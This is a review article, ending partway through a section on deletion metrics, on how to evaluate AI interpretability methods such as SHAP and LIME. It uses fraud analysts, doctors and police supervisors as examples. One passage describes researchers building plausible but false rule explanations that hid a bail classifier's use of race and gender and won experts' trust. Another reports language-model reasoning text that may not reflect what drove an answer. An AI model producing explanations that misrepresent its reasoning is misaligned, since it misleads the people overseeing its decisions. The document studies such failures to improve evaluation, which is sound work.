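# Testing interpretability methods with professionals who make high-stakes decisions

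## What an interpretability method shows a decision-maker, and three ways to test it

Interpretability methods show people why an AI model gave a particular output. Researchers design many of them for professionals who receive a model's output but make the final decision themselves, such as doctors, judges and fraud analysts. They hope that professionals who can see what drove an output will know better when to follow it. Researchers disagree about how to test this. Some score explanations by computer, without asking anyone to use them. Others compare explanations with reasons that people have written down, and others give them to working professionals and measure their decisions. A routine decision in online retail illustrates most of the points in dispute.

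### One flagged payment

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online merchant screens card payments. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1,000. The merchant's system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1 percent of the total) and rejects those that score above 617 (3.2 percent). Payments in between, where the model is least certain, go to a human analyst.

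Suppose an analyst is reviewing a payment with a score of 580. She can see the raw data: billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the type of browser and device, and the card's history. The score is the model's *advice*. Below the transaction details, a panel lists the six features that moved the score most, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away from fraud. That panel is the *explanation*. In an earlier experiment with the same merchant, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) chose those six from 111 features and put their names into plain language. The analyst then approves the payment, rejects it, or escalates it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

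Advice and explanation can succeed or fail separately. The score may be good and the panel useless, so when analysts do better with both than with neither, the whole gain may come from the score. To measure what the panel adds, an experimenter needs an advice-only arm, a set of cases in which analysts see the score but no explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

The six-feature panel is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. The experiments with professionals mostly use two methods of computing these numbers.

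Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the payment (5,000 in the fraud experiment), runs each copy through the model and records the scores. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to those scores, giving most influence to the copies that closely resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum can approximate a complex model near one payment, much as a straight line can follow a curve near one point. If the model bends sharply even near this payment, the sum fits badly and there may be no faithful explanation of this simple form. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

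Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP on them. SHAP starts from the average score over all payments, say 300, and reveals this payment's features one at a time. Suppose only two matter. Revealing the mismatched address first raises the expected score by 100, and the unfamiliar device then adds 180. In the other order, the device adds 60 and the address adds 220. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which is 160 for the address and 120 for the device. Together with the starting 300, these values add up to the payment's score of 580. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one attribution of this additive kind meets three conditions: the numbers sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose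 influence grows when the model changes never gets a smaller number.

When the analyst sees only six features, the visible numbers no longer add up to the score, and the hidden part can be large. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of SHAP on a model with 280 features at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, where the top fifteen features carried only about 46 percent of the total attribution. The choice of method also affects which features the analyst sees. Jesus and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method specific to tree-based models, on the same payments, with the same model and scores. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 percent of their chosen features, LIME and SHAP 41 percent, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5 percent, which is between one and two features out of six. An analyst who sees the output of one method cannot tell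 that another would have chosen different features.

The counterpart for images is the saliency map, a heat map over the picture. Single pixels mean little to a reader, so Ribeiro and colleagues divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, grey out different combinations of patches, and highlight the patches that raised the score for a given label. A radiologist would see a bright region on a scan but would have to work out for herself what in that region mattered.

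Some explanations show similar past cases instead of feature weights. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) show the analyst these cases as dots on a chart, coloured by how each case turned out. If many of the nearest dots are false alarms, the present alert deserves less trust. Two payments can match in everything but the amount and still be treated quite differently by the model, for example if its first rule splits payments at $10,000 and the amounts fall on either side. Weerts and colleagues therefore also measure similarity by SHAP values, so that neighbours are cases the model scored for similar reasons. Unlike an attribution, this kind of explanation gives evidence of how often the model has been right about similar cases. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score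 Differences* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a language model describe why a payment's score differs from those of comparable past payments.

Concept explanations replace raw features with terms that professionals use. A fraud analyst may learn little from "MCC=7801", a merchant category code, but more from "Suspicious payment". Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, trained a neural network that first predicts which of 14 such concepts apply and then computes its fraud decision from those predictions. The concepts are therefore part of the model's computation, whereas LIME and SHAP analyse a model that already exists. This approach requires training data labelled with concepts. Belém and colleagues had about 1,300 payments that people had labelled, and used the merchant's existing fraud rules to label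 millions more, which introduced some wrong labels.

Language models have added explanations in ordinary prose, which come in two easily confused forms. In one, a language model rewrites another model's attributions. The OCBC analysts had found SHAP charts slow to read, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn an entry such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34" into "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". The rewriting can introduce mistakes. In tests on 20 confirmed cases, the language models sometimes inflated SHAP values tenfold and misread what a ratio of credits to debits meant.

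In the other form, the language model gives the advice itself and its written reasoning serves as the explanation. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how far a reader can rely on such text. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step, let the model finish many times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two self-checking steps read almost identically, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability of that answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models, given only the text, identified the important steps better than a simple baseline but far less well than the data allowed. The study shows that reasoning can be readable without making clear which steps mattered. It does not settle what a doctor or analyst would make of such text, because the judges were language models and most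 of the problems were mathematical.

### Overreliance and underreliance

People want explanations for different ends. An engineer may be looking for a bug, and a compliance officer may be checking a rule. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, separate these uses, and note that a person who makes decisions with AI support commonly needs to know when *not* to rely on the AI. For the fraud analyst, a useful explanation helps her accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Four outcomes are possible:

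| | She accepts the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct decision |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use the two terms in this sense and reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. The table fits real work imperfectly. A score of 580 is neither right nor wrong until someone sets a cut-off above which a score counts as advice to reject. The table also has no cell for escalation. An analyst who agrees with the model may have reached the same view alone, which is why most of the 22 experiments in their review record a person's decision both before and after the advice appears.

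Overreliance and underreliance have to be measured separately, because an explanation can reduce one while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. An analyst who accepts everything never underrelies, but she overrelies every time the model is wrong. If the model is usually right, anything that makes her more compliant will raise her accuracy, even if she gets no better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, with no measurable change in how often participants overrode wrong advice. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to follow right advice than feature-based ones did, but people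 who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

This pattern is common but not universal. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) surveyed the experiments and concluded that explanations rarely produce appropriate reliance and sometimes harm it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an exception. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they gain by it, so an explanation helps when it makes checking easy. In one of its studies, the explanation made the AI's mistakes obvious, and overreliance fell to zero. Few fraud cases are that clear, because a mismatched address is a reason for suspicion but can also mean that the customer is sending a gift.

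### Three ways to test an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) groups tests of interpretability methods by who takes part and what they do, and the field still uses its terms.

*Functionally grounded* tests involve no people. The researcher computes a score that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses or how closely it tracks the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend these tests mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated, but also allow them when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

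*Human-grounded* tests ask people, often without special training, to do a simplified task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or say what change to a case would change the model's output. In the most common version, forward simulation, they see a case and an explanation and guess what the model will output. These tests are cheap, draw on a large pool of participants, and let the researcher vary one factor at a time. Liao and colleagues, among others, object that the simplified task may leave out what the real user needs. The fraud analyst, for example, already has the score on her screen and must judge whether to believe it, whereas forward simulation would ask her to guess it.

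*Application-grounded* tests have domain experts do the real task and measure how well they do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this the most direct evidence, because it tests the system for its intended purpose. They say experimenters should also compare the system's explanations with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Because experts are scarce and expensive, few experiments use them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, all of which measured reliance objectively, 20 used novices.

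Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the three kinds of test to inform one another, so that results from real tasks would show which easier-to-run measures are reliable. They did not determine which measures suit which applications.

### From proxy task to live decision

The application-grounded category includes studies where experts do the exact task and studies where they do what Doshi-Velez and Kim call a "simpler or partial task", and in either case the decision may affect nobody. Dividing studies into four levels separates these cases better. The lowest level is the *proxy task*, such as guessing the model's output. The second is the *vignette study*, where professionals judge prepared case descriptions. For example, the fraud analyst reads a summary of a payment and states what she would do. The third is the *archived-case study*, where she decides real past payments in her usual interface,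 though the merchant settled them long ago. The highest is the *live study*, where she works on current payments and her decisions take effect.

Both fraud experiments with this merchant were archived-case studies, but even these did not fully reproduce the job. One of the three analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the experiment was much less stressful than real reviewing because they had fewer payments to review in the time available. At least some of the analysts also seem to have checked the explanations against the raw data more carefully than they would have at work.

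A higher rung does not guarantee a better experiment. Three full-time analysts used the OCBC system on live alerts for a month, and 89 percent of the alerts were genuine, up from 61 percent under the bank's old rules. But the bank had introduced a new model and written explanations at the same time. The trial had no advice-only arm, so the effect of the explanations cannot be separated from that of the model, which could account for the whole rise. The analysts reported that the written reasons made alerts easier to triage, but this is evidence about their effort, not the quality of their decisions.

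The live rung adds consequence, meaning that someone other than the decision-maker bears the loss from an error and the decision-maker has to answer for it. If the analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. If she rejects an honest one, a customer is turned away and may not come back. Neither loss is hers, but in her ordinary work she gets regular feedback that includes specific payments she misjudged. Doshi-Velez and Kim say some systems need no explanation, either because their errors have no serious consequences or because long use has earned them trust; sorting mail by postal code is one of their examples. Laboratory studies often try to create a stake with money, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* includes an experiment that varies a bonus for correct answers. A bonus gives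 participants a reason to be careful, but they lose only their own money if they are wrong, and nobody will ask them to account for the error.

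## The case for testing with professionals, and the case for cheaper substitutes

A merchant that adds an explanation panel to its fraud analysts' screens wants them to stop more stolen cards and turn away fewer honest customers. Researchers who favour testing with professionals therefore compare analysts' decisions with and without the panel, and if the decisions do not improve, they count the panel as a failure whatever its other merits. Jesus and colleagues accept that an explanation should match what the model computed, stay stable between similar cases and be easy to read, but they think it can do all this and still not help in a particular job. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, which has worked only if somebody confirms having received and understood it.

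Asking professionals what they think of an explanation is a poor substitute for watching what they decide. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to research in which explanations led people to trust biased models. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their performance on a proxy task predicted their performance on the real task.

### Four requirements and three stages

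Amarasinghe and colleagues set four requirements for a convincing test. The task must be the one people will do at work, and the measure of success must reflect what the organisation wants. The data must come from the setting where the method will be used, with its gaps and oddities left in. The participants must be people who do the job. The experiment must also support sound conclusions, which requires suitable comparison groups, enough cases to detect an effect and statistics that fit the data.

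It is easy to choose the wrong measure. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, give the example of a city that sends inspectors to homes that may contain lead. If 5 percent of all homes have a lead hazard and 30 percent of the homes a model selects have one, inspectors using the model find hazards six times as often as they would with random visits, but 70 percent of their visits still find nothing. The city can make only a limited number of visits, so it should measure the share of visited homes that have a hazard. Accuracy over all homes would mostly reflect homes that inspectors were not going to visit. An explanation is useful here if it helps an inspector recognise some of the wasted visits in advance.

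Testing with professionals matters partly because a tool has to improve on what they can already do without it. An experienced inspector already does better than chance, and a tool that raises a novice to her level does not necessarily improve her own work.

An experiment with real experts and real records can still fail to show whether an explanation helps. Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthetists to judge, from records of past operations, whether a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall too low. The results strongly favoured the system, which showed a risk score and a SHAP explanation. But the comparison was with anaesthetists who had neither, so, as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, it gives no evidence about the explanation itself.

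Jesus and colleagues designed a method, XAI Test, to supply the missing comparison. Before collecting any decisions, the researcher writes down the hypotheses and then settles the set-up and the statistical tests. Professionals first decide with the case data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with the explanation added as well.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Data and score, against data alone | The effect of the advice |
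| Data, score and explanation, against data and score | The effect of the explanation, over and above the advice |
| Data, score and explanation, against data alone | The effect of the whole tool, with no way to divide the credit |

A merchant needs more than one of these comparisons. In the first experiment with the method, analysts were more accurate with the score and an explanation than with the score alone, but they were most accurate with neither. A later, stricter experiment did not reproduce this pattern. In the first experiment, a researcher who had measured only the effect of adding the explanation would have recommended a tool that made decisions worse.

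Jesus and colleagues prefer to measure accuracy, the share of frauds caught, and the share of honest payments wrongly rejected. The researcher knows the denominator of each in advance, and so can work out how many cases the experiment needs. The denominator for the share of rejections that were really fraud isn't known in advance, because it is the number of payments the analysts reject. The method also has the researcher time each decision and give some cases to every analyst, to see whether explanations bring the analysts' judgments closer together. Explanations from different methods should look alike on the screen, since otherwise a difference in layout could be mistaken for a difference in content.

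Even a meaningless panel might help analysts by making them pause and look again. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore added two placebo arms. One panel listed features picked at random, and the other listed features that could not matter, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address. If analysts do as well with these panels as with SHAP or LIME, the content of the explanation is not what helped them.

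### How rarely researchers run such tests

Suh and colleagues searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, included such a test.

That figure is probably much too low. The search phrases include "user experiment" and "human evaluation" but leave out "user study", a common name for such work. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 percent. But they cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had tested with users.

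Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some relied on two or three domain experts. Some simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with obvious errors.

Better-designed experiments still tend to test novices instead of professionals. All but two of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices. The studies had 309 participants on average, about a hundred times as many as the three analysts in each fraud experiment. Nearly half set tasks unrelated to anything the participants knew about, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Half of the research teams acknowledged that lay participants or unfamiliar tasks were a problem in their studies.

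### What the pooled experiments can and cannot settle

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published one of the largest meta-analyses of people working with AI, pooling 370 experimental results, mostly from older, non-generative systems. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance in units of the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). About half of the results came from set-ups that included an explanation, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites the analysis as evidence that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

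The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone.

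This result does not show that the earlier finding was wrong. The gain is measured against people working without any AI, so it includes whatever the AI's advice contributed. The analysis also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed from the others in task, participants or quality of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and describe the results as exploratory. They also excluded experiments with simple predictive models, which leaves out most tests of SHAP and LIME on fraud scores or medical risk scores.

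Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. The other participants were not all professionals, so this comparison does not measure the effect of expertise, but it suggests that results depend on whom researchers recruit. The tasks matter as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) lists the tasks in ten experiments that gave participants feedback on their performance. Predicting reoffending and screening baggage X-rays resemble real jobs, but participants also classified beer reviews, answered questions from a law school admission test, predicted basketball games and sorted recycling.

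Anyone can tell whether a beer review is favourable, but a lay person does not know what a normal payment looks like. An explanation of why a payment was flagged might therefore teach her something that a fraud analyst learned years ago. It could equally help only the analyst, who knows what an odd merchant code implies. Because a study of lay people can overestimate or underestimate how much an explanation helps professionals, no correction factor can convert its results into results for professionals, and a larger lay sample only makes the estimate for lay people more precise.

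### Why some researchers would screen first

Supporters of cheaper substitutes mostly agree that an experiment with professionals is the best evidence, but they object that nobody can run enough of them. The later fraud experiment needed seven arms of 500 payments, or 3,500 decisions, to compare three explanation methods, each in a single format with six features. Testing ten features or adding a chart of similar past cases would each have taken another 500 decisions. The experiment also used the same three analysts as the earlier one. With so few people, the researchers could not assign different analysts to different arms, so they randomised the payments instead. The results may hold for other payments of the same kind, but they are weak evidence about other analysts.

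Results also go out of date. The payments in that experiment came from the autumn of 2019, and the paper appeared in 2022. A merchant that retrains its model in the meantime has new scores and new explanations. More generally, Vaccaro and colleagues worry that findings about one generation of AI systems may not hold for the next.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed getting more from each experiment by collecting results in a large table, with a row for every real task and a column for every method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. Statistical analysis could then show which tasks are similar enough that success in one predicts success in another. But each cell requires an experiment in a real application, so a useful table would need many experiments.

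Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) make a more modest argument in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They observe that researchers often pick a few popular methods, leave the settings at their defaults and spend the whole budget testing those. A cheap screening step would at least improve the choice of what to test.

### Simulated users

Chen and colleagues' screening method, SimEvals, replaces the participants with a machine-learning model. One of their tasks was to detect a fault in a dataset, where the average age, 38, had replaced the recorded age of some high earners. The SimEvals procedure has three steps.

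1. The researcher assembles examples of exactly what a participant would see (here a set of records, the model's outputs and the explanations) and pairs each with the right answer, "faulty" or "sound".
2. The researcher trains a model on these pairs, much as a human participant would get practice rounds with feedback.
3. The trained model, or simulated user, answers for examples it has not met before.

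The researcher repeats this for every explanation method, and once with no explanation. If the simulated user does much better with SHAP than without it, the SHAP explanations contain information that the task requires. If the simulated user does no better, the researcher can drop SHAP before hiring anyone.

Chen and colleagues then compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers.

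| Task | Explanation shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the model's output | None | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| Detect the faulty ages | None | 67.3 | 40.7 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |

When one explanation gave the simulated user a large advantage, it also helped people. LIME was best for one task and SHAP for another, which is a good reason to screen methods for each task instead of looking for the best one overall. Small differences did not carry over to people. On the second task, SHAP slightly helped the simulated user, but people did slightly worse with it than without it, though the difference was within the margin of error. Simulated users were also far more accurate than people throughout, so their scores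 cannot be used to predict human performance.

For two of the three tasks, the people were crowd workers, with twenty in each condition. The match therefore shows that simulation can predict which explanations help crowd workers, but professionals may differ. A simulated user also has no deadline, doesn't get tired and has no experience of its own. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends simulation to save money but describes it as an unrealistic replacement for people, because cognitive biases also affect their decisions.

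Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried the method on a professional task, using the payments from the later fraud experiment. For each condition, they trained a simulated analyst on 1,000 payments and tested it on the 500 that the human analysts had reviewed. For each payment, it received the 112 features, the fraud score and, where there was one, the six-feature explanation. They measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

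| Shown with the payment data | Fraud model alone | Simulated analyst | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Score and SHAP | 10.9 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Score and LIME | 16.4 | 10.3 | 11.6 |

Martin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the conditions for either the simulated analyst or the human analysts. They conclude that the simulation's results agreed with the experiment's, and that the researchers could have used the simulation to learn that they should look for better explanations before the experiment.

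The agreement is weaker than it sounds. The margins of error are wide (for the simulated analyst with the score only, from 4.7 to 12.7 percent), and two imprecise tests will often both find nothing. On average, the simulated analyst lost less money with TreeInterpreter or SHAP than with the score alone, whereas the human analysts lost more with every explanation. Both did worst with LIME, but so did the fraud model, which used no explanations. Each condition used different payments, so the LIME set may have been harder.

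Martin and colleagues also tested the simulation on individual payments. They took pairs in which a human analyst had judged one payment fraudulent and the other not, and measured how often the simulated analyst rated the first as more suspicious. It did so in 68 to 73 percent of pairs, and the fraud score alone was higher for the first payment in 70 to 73 percent. The simulation therefore captured nothing about how analysts think beyond what the score did.

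Simulation may be more useful for suggesting designs that nobody has tried. When Martin and colleagues hid the payment data and left only the score and the TreeInterpreter explanation, losses hardly changed (7.2 percent against 7.1), so analysts might be able to save time by working from a much shorter screen. With LIME, losses rose to 15.2 percent. In interviews, however, the analysts said that when a payment is legitimate they consider all the features about equally important, which counts against a screen with only six. An experiment with analysts would be needed to find out whether they could adapt to it.

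### How much could an explanation add?

Guo and colleagues approach screening through decision theory. They treat an explanation as information, and value information by the improvement it makes possible in a decision. Let *s* be the true state of the case, such as whether a patient has a disease, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of action *a* in that state. An ideal reasoner who receives information *v* works out how probable each state is and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Her average result over all cases is

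R(V) = E<sub>v</sub> [ max<sub>a</sub> E[ u(a, s) | v ] ].

For the ideal reasoner, an explanation is worth R(data, advice, explanation) − R(data, advice). Guo and colleagues prove that this difference is always zero. A method such as SHAP computes its explanation from the case data and the model's output. She has both and knows how they relate to the explanation and to the true state, so she could work out the explanation herself, and receiving it changes none of her beliefs.

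A made-up example shows how much a heat map could help a doctor who reads scans imperfectly. A doctor deciding on biopsies scores one point for a biopsy that finds disease, zero for a needless one and half a point for leaving a patient alone. Half of the patients have a shadow on their scan, and 70 percent of those have the disease, against 10 percent of the rest. Without looking at the scans, her best policy would be to leave everyone alone, for an average of 0.5. An ideal reader biopsies every patient with a shadow and averages 0.6, which a heat map over the shadows cannot raise. A hurried doctor who overlooks half of the shadows averages 0.55. A heat map could raise her average by at most 0.05, by drawing her eye to every shadow.

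Guo and colleagues call the larger gap, between 0.5 and 0.6 in this example, the theoretic value of explanation, and use it as a first check on whether a task is worth studying. On real chest X-ray records, with the same payoffs, they estimate it at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score available without looking at any case. Almost every scan is unique, so in a naive calculation the ideal reasoner could memorise the answers and look perfect. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases, so the estimate depends partly on the grouping.

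An ideal reasoner who already has all of the model's inputs gains nothing from its score either, yet real analysts worked faster with one, so the zero is not an argument against explanations in particular. The proof does show that any benefit must come from the limits of real people. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limit. Some people take in the data imprecisely, as an analyst must when she has a minute to review more than a hundred features. Six highlighted features may be easier for her to connect with fraud than the full record. Others judge the probabilities correctly but do not consistently choose the best action. The proof also assumes that the person can see everything the model used. If a panel mentions a feature that is missing from the analyst's screen, it gives her new information.

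On this view, an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let anyone check the advice, and here Guo and colleagues disagree with *In Search of Verifiability*. For example, a notice that the model is often wrong about a certain kind of case doesn't show whether its advice is right in the case at hand, but it could still improve a doctor's decision by prompting her to give more weight to what she can see in the patient.

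How much explanations can improve decisions depends on how well people decide without them. Guo and colleagues showed this by reanalysing two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and without explanations they captured only about a fifth of the available value. Explanations raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were favourable, which they could already do well, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their calculation would have predicted the second result, though they did the calculation after the results were known.

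In the fake-review experiment, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, so most of the gain may have had little to do with the explanations' content. Without that placebo, researchers would have credited the method with the whole gain.

As an inexpensive first step, a researcher can use the calculation with a few professionals who decide cases without explanations, to see how much room they leave for improvement. Those professionals have to be the intended users, since a novice's mistakes are weak evidence of how much an expert could improve.

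### Explanations with other purposes

Both the experiments and the calculation rest on the assumption that an explanation is meant to improve the reader's immediate decision. Some explanations serve other purposes, so a method that doesn't help fraud analysts might still be worth having. The 2020 paper by Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrates several of these purposes with a system that police departments use to predict which officers are at risk of misconduct, so that they can offer those officers training or counselling.

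The developers of such a system can use explanations to find faults. For example, investigators often reach a verdict on an incident long after it happened. If the training data includes that verdict, the model learns from information it will not have when it makes real predictions. An explanation that ranks the case's status as highly important can expose this error. A test of this use should compare how many known faults developers or outside auditors find with and without the explanations.

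A police chief deciding whether to adopt the system wants to know whether its reasoning is sensible. Measuring whether chiefs adopt good models and turn down bad ones is better than measuring how much explanations raise their trust, because explanations can also raise trust in biased models.

Once the system flags an officer, a supervisor must decide what to do. If the explanation points to a run of stressful call-outs, changing the officer's duties may help. But feature attributions describe what moved the score, which may not be what causes misconduct, so the supervisor still has to judge whether the link is causal. The test is whether officers do better when supervisors use explanations to choose interventions, and it takes months of follow-up.

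The flagged officer may want to contest the score or find out how to lower it. The explanation should then help people get wrong decisions corrected. A researcher could plant errors in the records and count how many the affected people find, or compare how often appeals succeed with and without explanations. Advice on how to lower a score also has to be something a person can act on, so it can't depend on changing fixed traits such as age. When Amarasinghe and colleagues reviewed the methods available in 2020, they found none that a well-designed study had shown to work for any of these purposes.

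The law also imposes duties, which call for different tests. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Whether an explanation meets that standard depends on whether it is true and whether the person who receives it can understand and use it. The Act also requires that those who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. An experiment with professionals can measure overreliance directly. But even if an organisation found that explanations made no difference to its staff's decisions, it would still owe them to the people affected.

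## Automatic metrics: the case for them, and whether they predict usefulness

An applicant who is refused credit can rarely check whether the explanation she receives describes what the model did, and a fraud analyst looking at a panel of six features can't either. Researchers who favour automatic metrics, the functionally grounded tests that involve no users, start from this problem. They treat an explanation as a claim about a model. If the panel attributes a payment's score mainly to a mismatched address, that claim is true or false of the model regardless of who reads it or how well they decide afterwards.

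### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

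Jacovi and Goldberg also reject users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The highlights improve users' performance even though they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that user performance matters for judging whether an explanation is useful, but argue that it cannot establish whether the explanation is faithful.

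Whether an explanation is true can matter even when its user is performing well. A judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may take the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but false explanation may be the worst possible case. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built one for bail decisions. Their classifier was a set of if-then rules that used race and gender. They generated a second set that closely reproduced the classifier's outputs but replaced race and gender with features such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw the second set as when they saw its real rules. A test that measured experts' trust would have ranked the misleading explanation far above the true one. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and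 Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had warned that fitting explanations to people's preferences could build their biases into the explanations.

A heat map's appearance can also mislead researchers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods for drawing heat maps over images produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from. They compare these methods to an edge detector, which traces the outlines in any picture without using a model. The maps look sensible because they follow the outline of the object. An automatic check can expose this fault by scrambling the model's weights and testing whether the map changes.

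Another way to check an explanation method is to build a dataset that forces the model to rely on known features. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers gave text reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles could now predict the label, so a model trained on these reviews had to rely on them to reach its accuracy of more than 97 percent. The researchers then examined the model's attention scores, which are internal weights on each word that people often present as an explanation. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention, so anyone using the scores as an explanation would have missed the model's reliance on the articles.

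Metrics are also cheap and easy to repeat, so a researcher can run the same score on every new version of a model.

### How the scores work

For a feature attribution, the usual test of faithfulness is deletion. The researcher removes features from a case in the order of importance that the explanation gives them and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation has identified what the model relied on, the output should fall quickly. Let *f* be the model's output, *d* the number of features, and *x*<sup>(k)</sup> the case after removal of the *k* features ranked highest. One simple version of the score is

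Deletion = (1/d) Σ<sub>k=1…d</sub> [ f(x<sup>(k)</sup>) − f(x<sup>(d)</sup>) ] / [ f(x<sup>(0)</sup>) − f(x<sup>(d)</sup>) ].

Each term is the share of the original effect that remains after *k* removals, so a lower average is better. For insertion, the researcher starts with every feature removed, restores them in the same order, and averages the share of the effect that has returned, so a higher average is better. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of methods for images, describes a good heat map as one that produces a rapid fall under deletion and a rapid rise under insertion.

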